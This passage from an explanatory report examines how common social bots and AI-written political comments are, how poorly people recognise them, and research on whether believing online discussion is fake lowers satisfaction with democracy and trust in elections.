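| COVID-19 | 22% (10,098 of 45,590) | *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* |
| US elections, 2020 | 43% | Ng and Carley |
| An activist discussion | About 47% (44,121 of 93,499) | *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* |

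Some of this variation must be real, because operators have more reason to send bots into an American presidential election than into a discussion of a film. But the researchers also used different detectors, thresholds and training data. Ng and Carley note that many studies use a threshold of 0.5 rather than 0.7, which would have classified more of the accounts in their data as bots.

Their figures are also shares of flagged accounts, not corrected for the detector's errors. If BotHunter caught 80% of bots and wrongly flagged 10% of people, a flagged share of 21.9% would mean that about 17% of the accounts were bots. If it wrongly flagged 20% of people, the true share would be about 3%. These error rates are invented to show why the dispute over Botometer's false positives matters for these figures too.

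The election figure may be especially likely to include people misclassified as bots. According to Ng and Carley, accounts classified as bots post more often than others, retweet more and use more hashtags. A campaign volunteer who retweets her candidate 40 times a day, adding three hashtags each time, behaves the same way. Ng and Carley suggest that a bot share above 20% is a sign that bot operators have become interested in a topic, but it could equally reflect interest from enthusiastic supporters.

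The same program, BotHunter, classified about 20% of accounts as bots in data from 2023 to 2025. Ng and Carley take this as evidence that BotHunter still works, but a stable result could also mean that it misses new kinds of bots. When they had three language models write 20 tweets each about the coronavirus, BotHunter gave the tweets an average score of 0.69, just below their threshold for a bot. It might therefore classify as human many accounts that post AI-written text.

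### Where people are probably wrong

Yan and colleagues compared their participants' average guess of 31.9% with three figures for Twitter:

- Twitter's own estimate in 2021 that 5% of accounts might be spam or false;
- an estimate by Varol and others in 2017 that between 9% and 15% were automated;
- Elon Musk's claim that the share was as high as 20%.

The guess is higher than all three, and half of the participants put the share at 30% or more. It is probably too high as an estimate for all Twitter accounts. Some participants almost certainly gave estimates above 50%, which would exceed even the highest count in the table.

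The size of the gap is much less certain, because the guess and the benchmarks refer to different things. Yan and colleagues asked about "social media" in general, while all three benchmarks are for Twitter. Twitter's 5% also isn't a count of bots, because a person may run a false account. Twitter had reason to give a low figure, since its value depended on having real users, and Musk had reason to give a high one while he was fighting the company in court over his agreement to buy it.

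Participants may also have understood the question differently from the researchers, because it did not define "social bot". Yan and colleagues note that people use the term for anything from a fake profile to a fully automated account. Someone who counts spammers, paid commenters and abandoned accounts with no photograph might reasonably estimate that a third of all accounts are bots.

The evidence that people overestimate the number of bots is even weaker for political discussion. Ng and Carley's figure of 43% is too uncertain to show whether participants who were thinking of arguments they had seen on Twitter before the 2020 election guessed too high or too low. The participants' guesses would be too low if the figure is right, but too high if the detector mistook many campaign volunteers for bots.

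There is little data for comparing the perceived and measured shares of AI-written comments. The highest measured share on r/politics was 1.28%, but this covers only long comments in one month of 2023, and nobody asked that forum's readers for their estimates. There is no good evidence that a fifth of political comments now come from chatbots, for example, but no published count is recent or broad enough to rule it out.

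### Overestimating the number of toxic users

A related mistake, overestimating how many users post toxic comments, is easier to demonstrate because the belief and the measurement concern the same behaviour on the same platform. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 1,090 Americans. On average, participants thought that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, while the share in the platform's data was about 3%.

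Like the bot counts, the 3% figure comes from a classifier, but classification errors could not explain a gap this wide. Even if the classifier had missed two-thirds of the toxic users, the true share would be only about 9%.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues also tested the effect of telling people the real figure. Overestimating the number of toxic users made participants feel worse and see the country as in greater moral decline, and correcting the belief reduced these effects. The same correction would be harder to make for bots. A researcher can tell people that 3% of Reddit users post severely toxic comments, but would have to choose between estimates of 5%, 20% and 43% for the share of bots on Twitter.

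People probably overestimate the number of toxic users because a small group writes most of the severely toxic comments. A reader who sees abuse in every thread can easily assume that a large share of the forum's users are abusive.

The same could happen with bots. If 5% of accounts were bots and each posted eight times as often as a person, bots would write about 30% of the posts. A reader who judged the share of bot accounts by the posts in her feed would then give almost the same estimate as the participants of Yan and colleagues. Her estimate would be too high, even though she had judged her feed correctly. The real difference between bots' share of accounts and their share of posts seems to be smaller, however. In the 2016 American election data, bots made up about 14% of the accounts and wrote about 19% of the tweets.

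### Readers make errors as detectors do

Readers looking for AI text seem to mistake human writing for AI far more often than detectors do. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67.3% of the human-written posts and 43.0% of the posts that a language model had altered. When they failed to identify a human-written post, they either labelled it as AI (48 judgements, or about 22% of all judgements of human-written posts) or answered "don't know".

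If a reader made errors at these rates in a thread where 2% of the comments were AI-written, she would suspect about 23% of the comments, and people would have written nearly all of the ones she suspected. If the AI-written share rose tenfold, to 20%, she would suspect about 27%, so her impression of the thread would hardly change.

The participants knew they were supposed to look for AI, which probably made them more suspicious than ordinary readers. Even so, they labelled the AI-altered posts as human about as often as they labelled them AI, and *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* concludes that people assume a human author by default. This is compatible with a high general estimate of the number of bots, because a person can take most individual comments at face value and still believe, from news reports and arguments online, that bots are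 widespread.

People also have difficulty telling AI-written political posts from human ones. In November 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published two experiments by researchers at Georgetown University. According to Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026), the researchers showed 1,122 participants pairs of posts about the 2024 American presidential debate. In the pairs that tested recognition, one post came from a real social media user and the other from a language model. Participants identified the AI-written post 58.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with TikTok-style posts than with X-style posts.

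AI text was easier to spot in the test than in a real thread, because participants knew that one of the two posts was AI-written and could compare them directly. But some of the supposedly human posts may also have been written with AI, as Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, points out in SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026). He notes that the researchers used Botometer to screen out automated accounts, but a real person may still have used AI to write a post.

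The objection is sound but has little effect on the main result. If a tenth of the "human" posts were AI-written, participants could only have guessed in those pairs. Their accuracy in the other pairs would then have been about 59.6% instead of 58.6%.

### Signs that people look for

Participants in the Georgetown experiments were more likely to think a post was written by a human if it was negative and by AI if it was positive. Judging by tone works reasonably well on text from a chatbot with no special instructions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers of simulated Reddit conversations noticed that the AI versions were too polite and formal and lacked slang and swearing. But an operator can instruct a model to sound angry. A reader who relies on tone would then be most likely to trust comments meant to start a fight and to suspect people who write politely and carefully.

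Other signs contradict one another. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) examined the evidence people gave when they identified writing as AI-generated. Some cited errors, while others cited the absence of errors, because they thought a machine was too precise to make human mistakes. Many described a feeling, such as that the text was "soulless" or "just doesn't seem right". By these standards, almost any comment can look suspicious, and a reader who wrongly suspects one may never find out.

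The lack of feedback may be why experience doesn't help much. People who decide that a commenter is a bot usually scroll on without learning whether they were right, and they remember having met one more bot. Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues also received no feedback on their 20 labels, and they finished the task with a higher estimate and less confidence.

### Calling opponents bots

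A person's politics also affects which accounts look automated. Four studies with 1,986 participants in total, published in *Social Psychological and Personality Science* in 2023, found that partisans were more likely to attribute opposing views to bots. *Not our kind of crowd!* found that American Twitter users tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents. Participants' own party leanings explained some of their errors in telling human profiles from bots. Yan and colleagues warn that people may dismiss accounts they disagree with as bots.

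There are several plausible reasons why people suspect political opponents of being bots more often than allies. A view that few of one's friends hold can seem too strange for a real person to hold sincerely. People also see fewer of their opponents' everyday posts, such as those about gardens or football, which would make the accounts look human. And calling an opponent a bot is a convenient way to end an argument without responding to it.

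This bias doesn't necessarily make people overestimate the total number of bots. Suppose a thread has 100 liberal and 100 conservative commenters. A liberal reader suspects 20 of the conservatives and 5 of the liberals, while a conservative reader suspects 20 of the liberals and 5 of the conservatives. Both would say 25 of the 200 commenters (12.5%) are bots, and both might be close to the actual number. But they would mostly suspect different people, and each would think the other side had four times as many bots as their own.

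Partisan suspicion seems to conflict with the Georgetown finding that negative posts look human, since people often find their opponents' posts hostile. The two results probably concern different stereotypes. Partisans picture a bot as an angry account run for a political purpose, whereas people picture AI text as bland and cheerful. A furious post from the other side may therefore look like it came from a bot but not like a chatbot wrote it.

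### Accusations of "AI slop"

Accusations of AI use are a visible sign of suspicion. In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) searched 25 million comments posted from 2023 to 2026 on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology discussion site, for accusations that somebody had used AI. A language model judged 7,500 of the possible accusations, and the researchers classified 300 confirmed ones by what the accuser was trying to do.

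The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites. "Slop", a word for low-quality AI output, came to account for 94% of these labels. Miklian and Katsos also tracked older words for fake opinion, such as "shill" and "astroturf". These did not show the same rise, so the change was specific to AI and not part of a general growth in complaints about fakery. These figures describe how people worded their accusations and do not show how much the number of accusations changed.

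Miklian and Katsos then compared comments that people had accused of being AI with similar comments that had drawn no accusation. The stylistic features that statistically distinguish AI text from human text did not predict which human-written comments drew accusations. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* interprets the accusations as a kind of gatekeeping, in which forum members decide who sounds authentic enough to belong.

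That interpretation is plausible for many of the accusations, but some accusers may have used evidence that an analysis of style would miss. For example, a new account that posts five long answers in ten minutes is suspicious whatever its writing style. The comparison also gives little information about how often a language model really had written the accused comments.

People who write their own posts are sometimes mistaken for chatbots. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user named Campbell, who is deaf and struggled to communicate as a child. She came to rely on writing, and now posts in forums on subjects such as consciousness and Jungian psychology. Other users have repeatedly told her that her posts are not her own work, which she finds "quite frustrating".

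People now also use "AI-generated" to call writing dull. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found online reviewers who used the phrase for two books that cannot contain text by a language model. Other accusations in the study had better grounds, because several reviewers of the same book independently had the same suspicion, and some pointed to AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. Suspicion of a comment is likewise more credible when several people share it and can point to evidence other than style, such as an account that has posted the same story under two different names.

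### Rumours about bot campaigns

People also form beliefs about bots from news reports and rumours, which can reach far more people than the bots themselves. Lawfare, an American website about law and national security, reports that at least 37 accounts on X posted very similar messages within several hours. The messages supported Linda Reynolds, a former Australian defence minister, in her defamation case against a former staff member. The accounts had generic names, nonsensical biographies and photographs of women, and many claimed to be in the United States.

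There was good reason to think the accounts were inauthentic. But headlines across Australia led people to believe that a foreign state might be behind them, an unsubstantiated claim. Most Australians who heard of the affair presumably never saw any of the posts, but they could still have concluded from reports about 37 accounts that foreign bots were a normal part of Australian political argument.

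In October 2026, a rumour spread that strikes on Russian data centres had silenced Russian bots. It circulated with an unsourced graph, so nobody could check which accounts the graph covered, how anyone had identified them as Russian bots, or whether the numbers were real. Even a real fall in activity could have had another cause, such as a platform removing accounts or a news story ending.

The supposed mechanism was doubtful too. An operator in Russia can rent servers in another country, and the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in 2026 relied on ChatGPT, which does not run in Russian data centres. Yet people who already suspected that many of their opponents were bots found the rumour appealing because it let them test their suspicion. If a thread seemed quieter or friendlier that week, they could take it as proof.

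## Belief that online discussion is fake and trust in democracy

Voters can lose trust in an election because they think fake comments fooled other people, even if they believed none of the comments themselves. Suppose a voter supports the losing candidate for governor and has scrolled past hundreds of replies that she takes for the work of bots. She thinks they fooled many of her neighbours, so she doubts that the result reflects what people wanted. Communication researchers call this **presumed influence**, in which people are affected by their belief that a message sways others.

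The presumed influence of fake comments depends on how common a voter thinks they are and how well she thinks they work. If she believes half of all commenters are bots but that nobody listens to them, she has no reason to doubt the election result. In a close election, even a small presumed influence is enough to give her reason to doubt it. If her candidate lost by 20,000 votes out of a million, she only has to believe that fake comments moved just over 10,000 people, about 1% of voters, from her candidate to the winner.

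Believing that online discussion is fake gives a person a reason to question the legitimacy of an election result, but not the accuracy of the count. Surveys of election confidence may measure trust in either.

The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 shows how the belief that a campaign worked could matter more than its posts. That October, Americans on Twitter saw an average of about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). Gregory Eady, one of the researchers who measured this, suggested that even if the posts changed no attitudes, they may have done harm by convincing Americans that the campaign had worked.

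In a survey of 2,474 Americans, Nisbet, Mortenson and Li (2021) found that people who thought misinformation had more influence on others were less satisfied with American electoral democracy. Those who followed political news closely were more likely to believe in this influence, especially Democrats and independents. News reports may therefore be a more important source of the belief than anything people see in a comment section.

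### Suspected AI material and election confidence

The most direct evidence on AI and election confidence comes from *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Labarre and Christoffersen, 2026), which surveyed 1,003 American adults during the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 after it. In both surveys, people who reported seeing more campaign material they suspected was AI-generated had less confidence in the election.

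These answers measure suspicion of AI-generated material rather than exposure to it. Respondents count real photographs that they mistake for AI images, and they miss AI-written comments that they take for human ones. Campaign material is also a much broader category than comments.

A survey of about 1,200 Americans before the same election found a similar pattern. *Effects of AI Disinformation Content Exposure on Political Cynicism* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk about the survey by Bohan Zhang and colleagues. People who reported seeing more AI-generated disinformation thought it was more widespread. People who thought it was more widespread were more cynical about politics, and more cynical people were more inclined to reject election results. Zhang and colleagues interpret these links as a chain of effects that starts with exposure. However, they asked all the questions in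 one survey, so the chain could equally start with cynicism.

In *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions*, Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 3,600 Australians shortly before the May 2025 federal election and 3,720 just after it, including 2,361 who answered both times. Before the election, 44% expected generative AI to make elections less fair, and 10.5% expected it to make them fairer. Afterwards, 47% said that false information about candidates and parties had often or very often circulated online, but 78% said that votes had often or very often been counted fairly.

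People who thought false information was more common were also more likely to believe that candidates had misused personal data, that foreign groups had influenced the result, and that someone had bribed voters. They were no less likely to believe that the count was fair. This pattern fits presumed influence, since votes can be counted correctly even if false information misled the people who cast them.

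However, the same people were more likely to think there had been irregularities in the count, which is hard to reconcile with their belief that it was fair. This may be because some people tend to answer "often" whatever the question. That habit would create links between reports of false information and reports of other bad events, but hide a link between false information and doubts about the count, so the reassuring result on vote counting is less certain than it appears.

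People who had expected AI to make elections less fair were also less likely to be satisfied with democracy after the election (68%, compared with 78% of others) and less likely to have confidence in the federal government (39%, compared with 47%). After Biddle and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, and for belief that false information was common, the link between worry about AI and satisfaction was weak and only marginally significant. They do not claim that worry about AI caused the dissatisfaction.

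Over the campaign, satisfaction among Australians as a whole rose from 67% to 73%. Even if believing that false information is widespread lowers satisfaction, an election that people regard as well run can evidently outweigh that effect.

### The "botification" surveys

In *Disrupted Trust*, Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues (2025) use "botification" differently, to mean that heavy social media users themselves become more like bots, reacting automatically to whatever an algorithm shows them. They theorize that a flood of conflicting and emotional posts leaves people anxious and uncertain, which makes authoritarian ideas more attractive and weakens their trust in democracy.

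Two American surveys tested parts of the theory. In the first, of 1,906 people, heavier social media users expressed less support for democracy and were more willing to violate its basic principles in specific cases. The second concerned the murder of the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, a health insurer, in December 2024. Heavier users were more likely to consider the killing justified, as were people with more anxiety or stronger left-wing authoritarian views.

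Neither survey shows that bots, or the belief in bots, lowered trust. Finkelstein and colleagues measured social media use and describe their theory as preliminary. Social media use also isn't linked only to negative views of politics. In a survey of 20,338 American adults reported in Axios' *Super scrollers sour on democracy* (2026), people who spent more time on social media were also more likely to believe that ordinary citizens can influence what happens in the country. Someone who thought bots had drowned out real people would presumably be less likely to believe this.

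### Following the same people through an election

Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and R. Kelly Garrett tested presumed influence with a panel survey and an experiment, both summarised in Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy*. In the panel survey, which covered the 2020 presidential election, participants answered the same questions every three weeks from September 2020 to January 2021. The analysis used the roughly 670 people who completed all eight rounds.

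Like the German research on social media use and trust in government, the analysis compared each person's answers at different times. When people's rating of how widespread misinformation was rose by one point, their satisfaction with democracy tended to be 0.10 points lower, and when their rating of its influence on others rose by one point, satisfaction tended to be 0.13 points lower. Both differences are small, well under a tenth of a standard deviation.

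Events during those months could still have affected both answers. Donald Trump refused to accept his defeat, and his supporters attacked the Capitol. A liberal who watched this could have concluded that misinformation was persuading people and that democracy was working badly, without either belief causing the other. The results fit that explanation, since the link between presumed influence and dissatisfaction was strongest among liberals, weaker among moderates, and indistinguishable from zero among conservatives.

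The panel also does not show which belief changed first, because the analysis compared answers from the same round. Someone might have become unhappy with democracy first and then started to blame misinformation.

### Telling people that misinformation is common or rare

Experiments can test whether changing people's beliefs about misinformation changes their satisfaction with democracy. In October 2022, Mortenson and colleagues showed Americans one of four infographics, which described online election misinformation as widespread or rare and as persuasive or unpersuasive. A control group saw no infographic. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) report a similar experiment with 1,790 Americans. One group read an alarming article about disinformation, and another read a balanced article that cited the same research but added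 evidence of disinformation's limited reach. A control group read nothing.

The table gives the effect of each message compared with no message, converted to standard deviations.

| Experiment | Message | Effect on satisfaction with democracy | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortenson and colleagues | Common and persuasive | −0.14 | Yes |
| Mortenson and colleagues | Common but unpersuasive | −0.14 | Yes |
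| Mortenson and colleagues | Rare but persuasive | −0.08 | No |
| Mortenson and colleagues | Rare and unpersuasive | −0.21 | Yes |
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Alarming article | −0.11 | Yes, narrowly |
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Balanced article | 0.00 | No |

Mortenson and colleagues expected the most reassuring infographic to raise satisfaction, but it lowered satisfaction the most, although the effects of the four infographics did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that any mention of misinformation may now remind people of what they dislike about American politics. Participants also found the reassuring infographic less credible than the others and may have reacted against it.

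The way the researchers excluded participants could account for some of the drop. They removed people who failed a comprehension question about the infographic, but the control group saw no infographic and so wasn't asked the question. Judging from the published statistics, about 540 people remained in the control group and an average of about 410 in each of the others, though every group started with 650. If the 130 or so extra people missing from each infographic group were one point more satisfied with democracy than those who stayed, removing them would by itself have lowered the group's average by 0.24 points. The measured drops ranged from 0.15 to 0.38 points. A one-point difference would be large, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole drop.

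Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment avoids this problem, but its results don't fit the theory of presumed influence well. The alarming article raised the perceived threat of disinformation by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale and lowered satisfaction by 0.19. If the change in perceived threat had caused the drop in satisfaction, the balanced article, which reduced perceived threat by 0.81 points, should have raised satisfaction by about 0.9. It had no effect on satisfaction. The alarming article may have lowered satisfaction in some other way, such as by putting readers in a bad mood, or the drop may have been due to chance. Trust may also recover more slowly than it falls.

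Neither article changed people's willingness to accept election results, or their support for democracy as a system.

Other experiments offer conflicting evidence on whether news coverage of misinformation affects trust. Ross, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022), in *Russian meddling in U.S. elections*, tested news stories about Russia's campaign on 916 American social media users. Mortenson and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that greater concern lowers satisfaction. But Thorson, in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that such coverage had no measurable effect on political trust, though it led people to value traditional journalistic norms more.

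### Why some corrections help

By contrast, telling participants how few Reddit users post severe abuse made them feel better and see less moral decline. The difference may lie in what each correction implies about other people. Readers who learn that only 3% of users are that abusive can think better of the rest, whereas those who learn that misinformation rarely changes votes have to accept that people who voted for the other side meant it. Mortenson and colleagues similarly suggest that people may be disheartened to find that misinformation can't explain the country's troubles.

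The two projects also measured different outcomes, perceived moral decline and satisfaction with democracy. Good news about people does not necessarily make someone more satisfied with their political system. The Reddit correction also gave people a specific figure to compare with their own estimate.

Telling readers that there are fewer bots than they thought could raise or lower their trust in democracy. They may worry less about manipulation, but they will also have to conclude that real people wrote more of the nasty comments they have been reading.

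Messages about the election itself have worked better. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters. AI-written messages that rebutted election rumours in advance reduced belief in them and raised election confidence. The messages worked as well without human review as with it.

The useful part of such messages seems to be the facts about how officials protect elections. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, belief in false statements was 19.5% in the control group and 10.6% among people who read simple explanations of election security. Adding a warning about misinformation to the explanations evidently didn't help, since belief was 12.3% among people who read both.

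These messages address the fear that someone tampered with votes, but not the fear that bots manipulated voters. An election authority would find the second fear much harder to address, because it can describe how it stores ballots but has no comparable procedure for checking who wrote the comments.

### Whether suspicion or distrust comes first

A person who already thinks the political system is rigged has reason to suspect that online discussion is rigged too. In the Australian survey, believing that politicians in the government were corrupt was one of the best predictors of believing that false information was common. Voters for the losing Coalition also thought false information was more common than supporters of the winning Labor Party did. They may have been looking for an explanation for the loss, but they may also have been more suspicious before the election.

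Some evidence also supports the opposite order. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite an American panel study by Jones-Jang and others, in which people who thought they had seen more misinformation were later more cynical about politics. Both could be true, as seems to be the case with distrust and social media use in Germany.

One-off surveys, however large, can't show whether believing that commenters are fake lowers trust or whether low trust makes people suspect fakes. A panel that tests both orders, as the German one did, can do better, though it can't rule out the effects of outside events. The clearest design is a pair of experiments. In one, researchers would change people's beliefs about the number of fake commenters and then measure their trust. In the other, they would lower trust, perhaps with a true story about official misconduct, and then ask people to estimate the number of fake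 commenters.

Nobody seems to have run either experiment on comments. For the first, researchers could use published estimates, which differ widely. They could tell one group about Twitter's figure of 5% and another about the 43% that Ng and Carley reported for discussion of the 2020 elections, then explain the disagreement to everyone afterwards. The control group should read something of the same length on another subject, because if it read nothing, researchers couldn't tell whether any effect came from the numbers or just from being reminded of politics.

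An Australian experiment on AI and elections comes close to this design. Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025), in *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, planned to ask about 3,500 adults in December 2025 to imagine an election in an unnamed country. An investigation then reports on AI-generated false information in the campaign. The researchers randomly varied three details:

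- whether an electoral commission, independent fact-checkers or a social media platform carried out the investigation;
- whether the false information dominated online content about the election, made up a moderate amount of it, or was minimal;
- whether almost no voters, some voters or most voters could recognise AI-generated content.

The last two details match the two parts of presumed influence, which are how common the fakes are and how easily they fool people. Participants then rated their satisfaction with democracy and their trust in the election's outcome and legitimacy. If the "dominated" and "minimal" groups each have about 1,170 people, the experiment should be able to detect a difference between them of roughly 0.12 standard deviations, which is smaller than most of the effects Mortenson and colleagues found.

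The trial's registration lists it as completed, but no results appear to be public. Sanhueza's *AI, Misinformation, and Electoral Integrity* describes a version covering Australia and Canada, also without results. The results will show whether the reported amount of AI content matters, but not whether mentioning it at all does harm, because every version of the story mentions it. People may also judge an imaginary country's election more calmly than a real one their own side has just lost.

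The same survey asked Australians how much of the political content they saw during the 2025 campaign was AI-generated, with answers from "almost none of it" to "almost all of it". That would be a rare measure of how common people think such content is, although respondents had to remember a campaign from seven months earlier.

### The dispute over alarm about AI

In a March 2026 Marist poll, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterm elections. Researchers disagree about whether fear of AI in elections is a reasonable response to the technology or a problem in its own right.

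Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, call current concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". *Don't Panic Yet*, a longer version of the argument, concludes that the predicted effects of AI did not appear in the 2024 elections, mainly because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. In one experiment, nearly two million Americans received an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effects on their voting. The essay argues that attention to AI distracts from older threats, such as laws that keep people from voting and the intimidation of election officials.

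According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, one project that tracked misinformation about the 2024 American election found seven times as many crude fakes made without AI as AI-generated ones. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that fears about AI will prove exaggerated because most people will go on consuming little political news, but that AI will help weaker groups that previously couldn't afford to produce propaganda.

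Alarm can also have harmful political effects. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, the alarming article increased support for restricting online speech by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale.

Those who take the threat more seriously reply that changing votes is only one kind of harm. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as Strategy*, argue that propagandists increasingly aim to make people unsure what is true, which undermines shared facts and trust in institutions. An operator with this aim need not persuade anyone of a particular claim. Nate Persily of Stanford University similarly argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans are already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, that AI makes this worse, and that people surrounded by artificial media may also care less whether something is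 real.

They can also point out that the 2024 elections were a test of older models. Language models have since improved a great deal, and an operator can now run far more convincing accounts at lower cost. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes an AI agent, built by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, that passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks designed to catch automated survey answers. Agents like this could distort opinion polls, including the online surveys that researchers use to study trust.

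The two sides are partly talking about different outcomes. The advertising experiment measured voting, so it is good evidence against the idea that AI-written messages will easily swing elections, but weak evidence about whether people come to doubt what they read. One experiment in *Don't Panic Yet* does bear on trust. Removing political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election made no difference to how legitimate they thought the election was. But those were adverts, most of them presumably from known campaigns, so removing them can't show what happens when people suspect that other users are fake.

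The claim that alarm does more harm than AI content itself also goes beyond the evidence. To test it, researchers would have to compare the effects of both on the same measure of trust, and nobody seems to have measured how repeated exposure to AI-written comments affects trust in elections. The known effects of alarming messages are small, and Thorson found none on political trust. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect these effects to build up with repeated exposure, which is plausible, but the same argument applies to AI-written comments.

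Journalists can avoid some of the possible harm without ignoring real campaigns. Nisbet and Mortenson have criticised reports that give the amount of misinformation without comparing it with everything else people see.
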